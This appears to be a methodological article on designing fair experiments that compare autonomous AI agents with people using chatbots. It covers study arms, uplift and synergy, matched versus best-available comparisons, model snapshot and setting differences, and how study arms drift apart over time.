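# Fair baselines for comparing autonomous AI agents with people who use chatbots

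## What is being compared when an agent is set against a person with a chatbot?

Studies that compare an AI agent with a person using a chatbot test whether a language model gets more done by itself or when a person consults it. Both sides may use the same model, but software runs the work in one case and a person runs it in the other. The answer matters to employers deciding what to delegate, and to the companies and governments that write capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which extra safety measures begin to apply. Many of these thresholds refer to automating expert work or increasing what people can do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, reports that the thresholds often don't specify whether the human baseline is a person with AI or without it.

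### One task, four arms

The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generating text. A model does nothing between inputs, and developers add other software to make it usable. With a user interface and content filters, it becomes a chatbot. With a scaffold (which programmers also call a harness) that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a loop, it can become an autonomous agent, which works on a task without human help after the first instruction.

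Speeding up a slow program illustrates these terms. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 32 such tasks from scientific software and supercomputing competitions. In one, the program simulates air flowing around an airfoil. The new version must finish sooner while still completing all 250 rounds of the calculation and writing five full snapshots of the flow. A separate checker then rebuilds the program, tests its output and times it, partly on inputs the competitor has never seen. The score is the share of running time saved, 1 − *T*/*B*, where *B* is the original time and *T* is the new one, so halving the time earns 0.5. A program that gives a wrong result or is no faster scores zero.

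A study of this job can have four arms, or conditions.

In the human-alone arm, a programmer measures how long each part of the program takes to run, finds a routine that takes up most of the time, rewrites it, rebuilds the program and tests it. The programmer then repeats these steps for the next routine.

When the model answers once, someone puts the source code and the request into a single prompt and submits the reply as the entry. Nobody builds or runs the code first, so one misspelled variable name can reduce the score to zero.

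In the human-with-chatbot arm, the programmer still does the measuring, but copies the slow routine into a chat window and asks for a faster version. The chatbot may suggest spreading the work over several processor cores. The programmer decides whether that makes sense, pastes the code in, builds the program, gets an error message and pastes it back into the chat. The model receives only the information about the program that the programmer chooses to pass on, and no change takes effect until the programmer accepts it.

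In the autonomous-agent arm, the scaffold sends the model the task description and a list of available tools. The model responds with a command, perhaps to run a timing tool, and the scaffold executes it and puts the result into the next prompt. The model then issues edits, build commands and test commands in the same way until it submits or runs out of time. Liu and colleagues allowed eight hours per program. The 16 agents they tested cut the programs' running time by between 25.5% and 67.4% on average, and 472 of their 512 final programs were correct.

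Being able to try changes and measure their effects matters a good deal in this kind of work. In one of the programs, a code change gave a speedup of only 1.01 times by itself, but 6.4 times once another change was in place. A programmer or an agent can discover this by testing combinations, while a model that answers once has to guess it.

### What each pair of arms can reveal

Four arms make six pairs, and each pair answers a different question.

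| Arms compared | What the gap measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone and human with chatbot | What access to the model adds to a person's work | Whether the person adds anything to the model |
| Human alone and model answering once | Whether one unchecked answer is as good as a person's work | What tools, tests or a human partner would add |
| Human alone and autonomous agent | Whether the agent outperforms a person who has no AI | Whether a person with the same model would have done as well |
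| Model answering once and autonomous agent | What the scaffold adds: tools, feedback and further attempts | How either compares with a person |
| Model answering once and human with chatbot | What a person's questions, tests and judgement add to the model | Whether a scaffold would have added as much |
| Human with chatbot and autonomous agent | What changes when software takes the person's place in the loop | Whether the chatbot helped the person at all |

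Machine learning researchers have mostly compared AI alone with humans alone. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers conventionally consider a problem solved once the best system, working autonomously, surpasses a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues want far more testing of human-AI teams, but would keep the standalone tests for what they see as a different question.

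Why the human-alone baseline is not enough becomes clear with a little arithmetic. Let *H* be the average score of people alone, *C* that of people with a chatbot and *A* that of the agent. Then

*A* − *H* = (*C* − *H*) + (*A* − *C*).

The term *C* − *H* is the effect of giving a person access to the model, and *A* − *C* is the effect of having a scaffold do the person's part of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people alone save 30% of the running time and the agent saves 60%. If people with a chatbot save 58%, access to the model accounts for 28 points of the agent's 30-point advantage, and autonomy for 2. If they save 32%, autonomy accounts for 28 points. If they save 70%, the agent is the worse choice, even though it saves twice as much time as people alone. A study without the human-with-chatbot arm measures only the sum of the two effects, so it can't distinguish these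 three cases.

With the missing arm added, the agent may still have had a newer model, better tools or more hours. The study's purpose determines whether it should equalise these or give each side the best it could have in practice.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) came close to the full design in *CentaurEval*. They had 45 computer science students and recent graduates each do two programming tasks alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They also ran Copilot, using Claude Sonnet 4, without human input on a fixed set of 450 tasks from the same templates. People alone solved 18.89% of their tasks, people with Copilot solved 31.11%, and Copilot alone solved 0.67%.

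Most of the agent's failure resulted from how the tasks were selected. Luo and colleagues accepted a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its instances and none of the other leading models solved more than 10%. They also added tedious components to make purely manual work inefficient, which favours the people with Copilot over the people without it. The experiment does show that tasks existed in mid-2025 on which people with an assistant succeeded far more often than the assistant alone. It doesn't measure how common such tasks were in ordinary programming, and Luo and colleagues expect agents to solve some of them unaided as models improve.

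### Uplift, augmentation and synergy

Uplift is the improvement in a person's results that comes from access to an AI system, or *C* − *H* in the equation above. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents different uses of the term. The UK AI Safety Institute has used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next, with no person involved. The baseline also needs to be stated. Bengio and colleagues give the example of people who have the internet but no AI, a higher bar than people with neither.

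A team of a person and an AI shows augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. These definitions come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews, with or without an AI's prediction. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points, which is augmentation, but there was no synergy because people with the AI did worse than the AI alone. When the task was to classify images of birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy. To explain the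 difference, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at telling when to trust it.

The meta-analysis covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled effect for augmentation was 0.64, a medium to large gain, which means that people did better on average with AI than without it. The pooled effect for synergy was −0.23, a small loss, because the person and the AI together did worse on average than the stronger of the two alone.

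Results varied widely around these averages. Teams showed a loss (−0.27) on tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options and a gain (0.19) on tasks in which they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The relative strength of the people and the AI mattered even more. Teams beat both when people outperformed the AI (0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people (−0.54).

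These results are partly dated because most of the systems were not generative AI. In more than 95% of them, the AI gave input and a human made the final decision, which is different from a conversation with a chatbot about a slow program.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find, screen and read the studies, and by late October had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. They again found positive augmentation (0.53) and negative synergy (−0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which the 2024 analysis could examine in only three experiments. The researchers treat the benefit of dividing the task as a hypothesis to test, because the studies also differed in many other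 ways.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update, fewer than one in eleven, came with an AI-alone arm. This may be the update's most telling figure for the choice between an agent and a person with a chatbot. Researchers have often measured uplift but have seldom checked what the model would have done without the person. Even where they did, "AI alone" can mean anything from a model that answers once to an agent with tools and hours to spend. A team that shows synergy when compared with a single-answer model may well do worse than an agent.

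Still, mixed groups of humans and AI models can be more accurate than either kind alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes this result from an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written patient cases. The humans and models made different errors, which cancelled out when their separate diagnoses were combined. When a doctor talks to a chatbot instead, the model's answer may sway the doctor's before the two have made separate errors that could cancel out.

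### Autonomy is a matter of degree

The word "agent" has no standard definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) show this with definitions from two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that follows a fixed script might meet OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent prefer to ask how agent-like a system is on several dimensions, including autonomy.

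*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, which makes it a design choice separate from the agent's capability. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the case of the slow program, an operator decides what to optimise and calls on the AI for particular pieces. A collaborator divides the routines with it. A consultant lets the agent plan and edit, and answers its questions, such as how much rounding error the simulation can tolerate. An approver mainly gives or withholds consent, and an observer watches. The model and tools can be identical at all five levels. The human-with-chatbot arm is near the operator level and the autonomous-agent arm is near the observer level, and much real work falls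 between them.

Small amounts of help can improve results. Luo and colleagues ran an extra condition in which a researcher stepped in only when Copilot hit a procedural failure, and gave no advice about the problem itself. The share of tasks solved rose from 0.67% to 2.89%, and the share of individual test cases passed rose from 19% to 30%, not far below the 34% that people passed working alone.

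Even an agent that runs without human help after the first instruction depends on earlier human work, because someone wrote the prompt, chose the tools and built the scaffold. *ISO-Bench* (2026) tests agents on speeding up the software that runs language models. On one codebase, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 46.2% of tasks with the Claude Code scaffold and 28.2% with the TRAE scaffold. On another, it succeeded in 26.7% with Claude Code and 80.0% with TRAE. A score in the autonomous-agent arm therefore reflects both the model and the human engineering around it.

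A hiring test at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to separate an autonomous agent from a person with a chatbot. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a two-hour exercise in which applicants, who were allowed to use AI, made a program run in fewer cycles on a simulated chip. Hume also gave the exercise to Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. It passed the threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it had wrongly concluded that memory bandwidth ruled out further progress, as most humans do. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick, and at two hours its score matched that of the best human, who had relied heavily on the older Claude 4 and steered it throughout. Hume hadn't suggested a method, but giving the cycle count revealed that the apparent limit was false, so the run no longer belonged in the autonomous-agent arm.

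## Which question decides what must be held equal?

Whether Hume's hint spoiled the comparison depends on the question being asked. An employer planning how to use the model might want the hint left in, since a manager can name a target in a minute. A difference in model, tools or budget is likewise a flaw for one question and part of what the study should measure for another.

People have at least three reasons for comparing an agent with a person who uses a chatbot. They may want to know what autonomy adds to a given model, which option a buyer or a laboratory should choose today, or whether the person still adds anything to the agent.

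### Three differences between expected scores

An expected score is an average over many tasks and attempts. *A* again stands for the agent and *C* for people with a chatbot, now written *A*(*m*) and *C*(*m*) to show which model *m* they use. *J*(*m*) is the score of people who work jointly with the agent. "Best" means the strongest model and tools each side could have.

| Question | Difference | What has to be equal | What may differ |
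|---|---|---|---|
| What does autonomy add to this model? | *A*(*m*) − *C*(*m*) | Model snapshot, tasks, background information, testing tools, scoring, stated budget | Who runs the work: a scaffold or a person |
| Which option is the better choice today? | *A*(best) − *C*(best) | Job, standard for accepting the work, date, limit on money or time | Model, tools, scaffold, training |
| Does the person still add anything? | *J*(*m*) − *A*(*m*) | The whole agent: snapshot, scaffold, tools, computing budget | Human time |

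The autonomy question calls for a matched comparison, in which both arms use the same model snapshot (one fixed, dated version of a model) under the same stated conditions. If the agent working on the slow program can run a timing tool, the person needs one too, or the tool will account for part of the gap. The scaffold can't be matched because it does the job that the person does in the other arm.

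A buyer needs a best-available comparison, in which each arm uses the strongest model and tools it could have in practice. Requiring both arms to use the same model could lead to bad advice. For example, if a company sells its newest model only as part of an agent, testing that model in a chat window evaluates a product that nobody can buy. A laboratory with unreleased models has more options than its customers, so its answer may differ from theirs even on the same day.

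Invented numbers for the slow program show how much the answers can differ. With an older model, people using the chatbot cut the running time by 48%, and the agent cuts it by 42%. A newer model comes only as an agent, which cuts the time by 55% alone and 63% with a person working alongside it. With the older model, then, the agent does 6 points worse than people using the chatbot. The best agent working alone does 7 points better than people with the best chatbot, and adding a person to the newer agent gains another 8 points. A journalist could report that agents lose to people with chatbots, that agents win, or that agents need people, and each report would be correct for a different question.

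The matched result also helps to explain the buyer's result:

*A*(new) − *C*(old) = [*A*(new) − *A*(old)] + [*A*(old) − *C*(old)] = 13 − 6 = 7.

The agent's advantage comes entirely from the newer model. If the company later offers that model as a chatbot, the advantage may disappear, and a buyer who saw only the best-available comparison would have no reason to expect that.

The better choice can also change with the size of the budget. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than agents. To find it, METR would estimate the scores of agents and humans as functions of cost. METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In an overview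 of such metrics, METR (2026) notes that expenditure can also mean tokens or time. For a buyer choosing between an agent and a person with a chatbot, the human scores would have to come from people using chatbots, and the human costs would have to include the chatbot.

In the 1960s, the medical statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch drew much the same distinction, separating "explanatory" trials, which help researchers understand how a treatment works, from "pragmatic" trials, which inform real decisions (*The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials*). *Attitudes in clinical trials* (Armitage, 1998) adds that the explanatory attitude concerns the effects of treatments under ideal conditions.

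Schwartz and Lellouch's example was a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make them more sensitive to the radiation. If researchers want to learn whether the drug has this effect, they should make the control group wait 30 days too. If they want to learn which treatment to offer, they should start the control group's radiotherapy at once, as a doctor would, because a delay would handicap that group for no reason. According to *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, Schwartz and Lellouch began their 1967 paper by claiming that most trials are inadequately formulated from their earliest stages.

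### The case for testing people and AI together

A more basic complaint from some researchers is that their field rarely tests AI with a person present. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI system solve a task jointly. They argue that evaluations direct research, so tests without people steer developers towards replacing people. Tests with people can directly measure whether a system is helpful and whether users can understand it, and can also be harder and more realistic than existing benchmarks.

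Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes the design in more detail. Organisers have to specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can see and do, and how scoring works, including the limits on tokens and time. They can then summarise the results for model *i* as a production function, the economist's formula for output as a function of inputs:

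*Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*).

*Y* is performance, *K* is the budget of tokens or computing, and *L* is minutes of human time. The person alone scores *f*ᵢ(0, *L*), the AI alone *f*ᵢ(*K*, 0), and the two together *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*). The person therefore adds *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*) − *f*ᵢ(*K*, 0), which is *J*(*m*) − *A*(*m*) with the budgets written out.

Writing them out exposes a catch. The team has used as much computing as the agent alone and some human time besides, so a positive difference doesn't mean that the human time was worth paying for. If a minute of the person's time costs *w* and a token costs *p*, the same money would have bought *wL*/*p* more tokens. The person earns the wage only if

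*f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*) > *f*ᵢ(*K* + *wL*/*p*, 0).

Suppose the programmer who raised the newer agent's saving from 55% to 63% worked for an hour and cost $90, and a million tokens cost $10. The same $90 would have bought 9 million more tokens. If the agent could have reached 66% with those tokens, the money would have been better spent on them, even though the programmer added 8 points.

Unequal computing budgets occur in real experiments. Luo and colleagues gave both sides the same model, but people with Copilot used an average of 2.20 million tokens per task, while Copilot alone used 0.50 million. The extra tokens probably don't explain why the people did so much better. Even with ten attempts at each task, which would take about 5 million tokens at that rate, Copilot alone solved only 3.11% of the tasks, a tenth of what people with Copilot solved in a single attempt.

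Kulveit and colleagues share Haupt and Brynjolfsson's worry about replacement. They call the habit of comparing solo AIs with solo humans the "Replacement Paradigm", and argue that it also neglects abilities that matter in a partner. Most benchmarks reward confident, definitive answers, and few give credit for asking a good clarifying question, admitting uncertainty, giving an explanation the user can act on, or leaving the user more skilled. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that maximising an AI's accuracy by itself can make the human-AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict how a highly complex model will behave.

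Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first experiment that takes real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from open-source software projects and assigns participants to one of four conditions: human alone, AI alone, human and AI working at the same time, and human and AI taking turns. Researchers would count resolved issues and hours, check how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI, and test people's unaided skill before and after. The team concedes that such studies are slow and expensive and that people vary. They would therefore screen models with cheap tests of the AI alone, use simulated users for quick design work, and keep real participants mainly for systems close to release. They don't trust simulated users for later stages because the simulations probably lack much of the fatigue, emotion and bias of real people.

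Both papers are mainly about what developers should aim for. A buyer could agree with both and still find that today's agent does a particular job better by itself. But their claim that a model's solo score is a poor guide to how well it assists bears directly on fairness.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the best model for doing a task may not be the best for advising on it. Models did seven realistic work tasks and also wrote advice for a weaker model that then did the same tasks. On five of the seven, the model that did the work best did not give the best advice. On three, the weaker model ranked higher with no advice than with advice from any model. These figures may not carry over to people, who might ignore bad advice or ask for better. If the general pattern does, a researcher who matches the two sides by giving both the strongest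 solo model may have chosen the best model for the agent but not for the chatbot user. Repeating the comparison with several models would show whether the result depends on that choice.

### How much of the joint score does the agent reach alone?

Advocates of "cyborg evals" want to use the person's contribution for forecasting. A cyborg, like a centaur, is a person working with an AI. The idea is to track the share of the joint score that the AI reaches by itself,

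*A*(*m*)/*J*(*m*),

from one generation of models to the next. When the share reaches 100%, the person no longer improves the result. The measure needs no human-alone arm, a practical advantage now that few programmers are willing to work without AI.

The share depends on the scoring rule. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, Copilot alone reached about 2% of the joint score when scored by tasks solved, but 38% when scored by individual test cases passed (19.23% alone against 50.27% jointly). A forecaster would draw very different conclusions about the same work from these two shares. Strict pass marks make the person look indispensable because an almost correct program counts for nothing. A forecast therefore has to keep the same scoring rule and comparable tasks from one generation to the next.

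The share can also exceed 100%, and was 106% in the hotel-review experiment. People could have matched the AI by accepting all its answers, but they did worse because they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

Chess is the standard example of how this may develop. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for some years people working with chess programs could still beat the programs alone. Players disagree about when that advantage ended, with suggested dates from about 2010 to 2017. Some think it survives in correspondence chess, where a player may have days for each move. Part of the disagreement is about what to hold equal. A person who studies a position for days might improve on a program running on the same computer, but a much larger computer might find the same improvement. If so, the person adds something when both sides have the same hardware, but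 not when they have the same budget and the person's pay could go towards the larger computer instead.

### When identical conditions are unfair

The same conditions may test a person and a model differently. A person reads slowly, tires and forgets. A model can process thousands of lines of code in seconds, but it retains nothing from earlier jobs unless the scaffold supplies it, and it may lack information about customs that a colleague would take for granted.

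Psychologists have long faced this problem when comparing infants with adults, or animals with humans. Their solution is to distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it actually does in a given test. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies, for example, expect things to fall, and they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys because they have poor motor control, so their behavior hides what they know. Firestone adopts the term "species-fair" for comparisons whose results aren't decided by such incidental limits.

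Firestone describes three ways to achieve this, using examples from image recognition. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make a network mistake a cat for a dog, which some researchers took as proof that machines see quite differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that still fooled networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.

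Another way is to give people a machine's limitation. Networks had labelled meaningless patterns as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

Sometimes the two sides need different materials. Ullman and colleagues used human subjects to select patches of images, and found that people abruptly stop recognising an object when the visible patch shrinks below a certain size, while networks get worse only gradually. When Funke and colleagues used a network to select the patches instead, the network's accuracy dropped just as abruptly.

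These adjustments don't always close the gap between people and machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. Firestone found no difference in test conditions that could explain this, and so considers the gap real. The networks in these cases are long out of date, but they show that fairer conditions can confirm a difference as well as remove it.

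*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute about grammar that involves systems much closer to chatbots. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", where "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the words in between. People did better on the difficult ones. Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no explanation of the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

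Supporters of strict equality can cite this case, because the original conditions were unequal and Lampinen made them less so. But a few examples in a prompt aren't identical to a training session, so someone had to judge that they were close enough.

Such judgements can be hard to settle. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "if ABCD becomes ABCE, what does IJKL become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that rearranging the alphabet lowered the models' scores, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People can look back at the rearranged alphabet, and Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the models' lower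 scores. Whether the interpreter removes an irrelevant obstacle or does part of the puzzle for the model depends on what one thinks the puzzle tests. A buyer can ignore the dispute, since an agent on sale today normally comes with such tools.

A strong objection to all this is that every departure from equality gives researchers room to favour a side. They can keep adding examples, tools or practice for the arm they prefer, and stop when they like the result. Even honest researchers can do this. Suppose that two arms are equally good, and that each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. A researcher who tries ten equally good versions of one arm's instructions and reports the highest score will, on average, put that arm about 6 points ahead.

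Identical conditions don't remove all of this freedom, because researchers still choose the people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner observes that critics examine a machine's performance closely but seldom examine how researchers selected and scored the human performance they compare it with. Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability. An agent that loses to a rested specialist in ideal conditions may still do better than the person who would otherwise do the job.

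A reasonable compromise is to decide what help each side gets before anyone sees the scores, and to publish the result under identical conditions next to the adjusted one. If the two results agree, the fairness dispute matters little, and if they disagree, as they did for nested grammar, readers at least learn that the instructions determined which side won.

Which adjustments make sense still depends on the question. For example, the agent may keep failing on the slow program because nobody told it which file format the checker requires. In a matched comparison, both sides should learn the format before they start, because the aim is to compare a scaffold with a person, and knowing a file format isn't a relevant difference between them. In a buyer's comparison, the agent should get the instruction if the buyer's staff would realistically think to write it, and the time they spend writing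 it should count as part of using the agent. When the question is whether the person still adds anything, noticing the omission may be what the person adds. If so, a researcher who puts the format in the agent's prompt beforehand credits the agent with the person's contribution.

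## What does it take to give both sides the same model?

A matched comparison needs the same model snapshot on both sides, and a product name isn't enough to identify it. People usually reach a model through a consumer chat product such as ChatGPT, while an agent's scaffold sends requests to the model directly through the developer interface (API). In 2025 the name "GPT-4o" covered different models in the two places. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, the company had just updated the version in ChatGPT, while developers who requested "gpt-4o" still got a snapshot from August 2024. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* lists the ChatGPT version at $5 per million input tokens and the developer version at $2.50. Researchers who gave people ChatGPT and built an agent on "gpt-4o" could truthfully have written that both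 sides used GPT-4o, even though the models differed.

Developers can now request the model behind ChatGPT as "chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI can point to a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a snapshot under this name on 5 May 2026 and new ones on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Each time, OpenAI recommended a model other than chat-latest for developers' own products: GPT-5.5 in May and June, GPT-5.6 Sol in August and the GPT-6 family in October. A person who stayed with that ChatGPT model and an agent built on OpenAI's recommendation would therefore have used different models throughout this period.

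A report can be more exact about which model it tested. In November, METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, dating its observations to 23 September and identifying the snapshot as the one it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Readers can therefore tell that the results come from an early version, which may differ from the one Anthropic later released.

### The same snapshot with different settings

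Two study arms that use the same model snapshot can still get different answers, because the provider chooses many of the settings in a chat product, while the developer chooses them in an agent.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. OpenAI made medium effort the default when it released GPT-5.5 to developers in April 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Researchers who set the agent to maximum effort and leave people with the chat product's default give the agent more thinking per question. The effort labels also don't carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe thinking time as "not directly comparable across different models" because the company tunes each model separately. GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off and doesn't let developers change the temperature, which controls how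 much chance affects the model's choice of words. Anyone moving an older agent to GPT-6 Astra may therefore have to change its settings.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Classmethod, a Japanese software company, points out that chat products come with a long one from the provider, while the developer interface has none until the developer writes one. The provider can also change its prompt during a study, which could alter the model's answers to programmers. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. The two arms can share the facts in a system prompt, such as a required file format, but not the exact wording, because instructions for running commands make no sense in a chat window.

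Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, has varied under the same model name. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists a context of 400,000 tokens for the ChatGPT alias and replies of up to 128,000. Another version of the page, OpenAI's *chat-latest*, lists 128,000 and 16,384. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was recommending to developers in May and June, accepts a million tokens of context. At roughly ten tokens per line of code, a reply of 16,384 tokens holds about 1,600 lines, so a person might have to request a long program in pieces, while an agent could get it all at once. Agents can also use compaction, in which software condenses the older parts of a conversation to free up space. A person in a chat window may have to start a new conversation and explain the problem again.

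Web search or code execution can decide the result even when both sides use the same model. In a public contest such as the NanoGPT speedrun, earlier winning entries are online, so a side with search can look up improvements that the other side has to discover. Either both sides should have search or neither should. Code execution in the chat window matters less if the person can run programs on their own computer.

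Memory between sessions affects studies in which each person does several tasks. A chatbot that remembers the first task may do better on the second, while an agent usually starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. The chatbot may also remember material from outside the study. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT Business describe an optional feature, introduced in August 2026, that brings context from selected apps and websites into chats on a Mac. It is off by default for business accounts. Fresh accounts with memory turned off solve the problem for a matched comparison, but a buyer whose staff would leave memory on should test the chatbot with it on.

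Usage limits can be mistaken for a lack of ability. OpenAI's developer interface has monthly limits that depend on the customer's tier, and it rejects requests when traffic rises too quickly or spending reaches a cap the customer has set. If the agent's scaffold doesn't retry, a rejected request can end the run with a score of zero. A person who reaches the limit of a chat subscription loses working time. Researchers should buy enough capacity for both sides beforehand and log any interruptions.

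Safety filters are the hardest of these settings to control, because they can change which model answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and lost permission to offer it freely three days later. It then brought the model back under the same name with a new cybersecurity filter, which sends blocked prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on Mercor's own benchmarks. The returned version solved 54.8% of software engineering tasks, about 10 percentage points fewer than the original. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from the records of running systems, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On office work such as professional services, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

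Mercor attributes the lower coding score to the filter, and the scores are consistent with that, since office tasks contain little that a cybersecurity filter would flag. Such a filter may trigger more often in one arm of a study than in the other, because an agent that sends the model hundreds of error logs has more chances to set it off than a person who asks a dozen questions. The rules also differ between closely related models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 also hands flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior during agent work and can stop a conversation for review, so a check meant for agents may interrupt only one arm. Where the provider reveals which model answered each request, researchers should report the share of requests in each arm that went to the fallback model.

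For a matched comparison, the simplest way to control most of this is to build a plain chat window on the developer interface. The person then talks to the same dated snapshot as the agent, at the same reasoning effort, without hidden instructions or memory. However, participants lose a product they may know well. A best-available comparison should use the chat product as sold, because its search, memory and system prompt are part of what people buy, and should state the settings.

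Even when a model has a fixed name on the developer interface, a study needs to report the date it used the model, because performance can change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a fault that had degraded its understanding of images, advising customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In February it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for developers without changing the model itself. The speedup should not have improved the answers, but it could let an agent with a time limit make more attempts.

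### How the arms drift apart

Studies with people run for weeks or months, but researchers can repeat a set of agent runs in a day. Given enough machines, all 32 programs in Liu and colleagues' benchmark fit into one eight-hour session. New models arrive faster than most human studies finish. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 to developers on 5 March 2026, GPT-5.5 on 24 April, GPT-5.6 on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at intervals of seven to eleven weeks.

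*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two METR trials that show the difference in pace between trials and model releases. The first used data from February to June 2025. The second began in August 2025 with developers using the latest AI tools, and METR reported on it in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and a new set of OpenAI coding models arrived between those dates, in November 2025. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) identifies their arrival as the moment when coding agents became reliable enough for much of Willison's daily work. When a trial runs through such a month, its first and last participants have different tools, even if both groups use "the latest AI tools".

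Models can also become unavailable during a study. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left them available to developers for the time being, so researchers could still run an agent on GPT-4o after their participants could no longer use it in ChatGPT. Fable 5 was withdrawn far more abruptly, and a team that had recruited people to use it in June would have had three days to run its study. The 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* said that rapidly evolving systems and shifting baselines were among the problems that make such experiments hard to interpret.

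The temptation comes at the end of the study. The human sessions are over, a better model has just come out, and rerunning the agent on it costs a day and some tokens. Rerunning the people would cost another few months. If the researchers update only the agent, they get a comparison like this one, with invented scores:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| People with the chatbot | 50 | 62 |
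| Agent | 44 | 60 |
| Agent's lead | −6 | −2 |

The agent is behind with the old model and behind with the new one. But the researchers have only the old score for people, 50, and the new score for the agent, 60, so they report that the agent is 10 points ahead. The equation for their result shows what went wrong:

*A*(new) − *C*(old) = [*A*(new) − *C*(new)] + [*C*(new) − *C*(old)] = −2 + 12 = 10.

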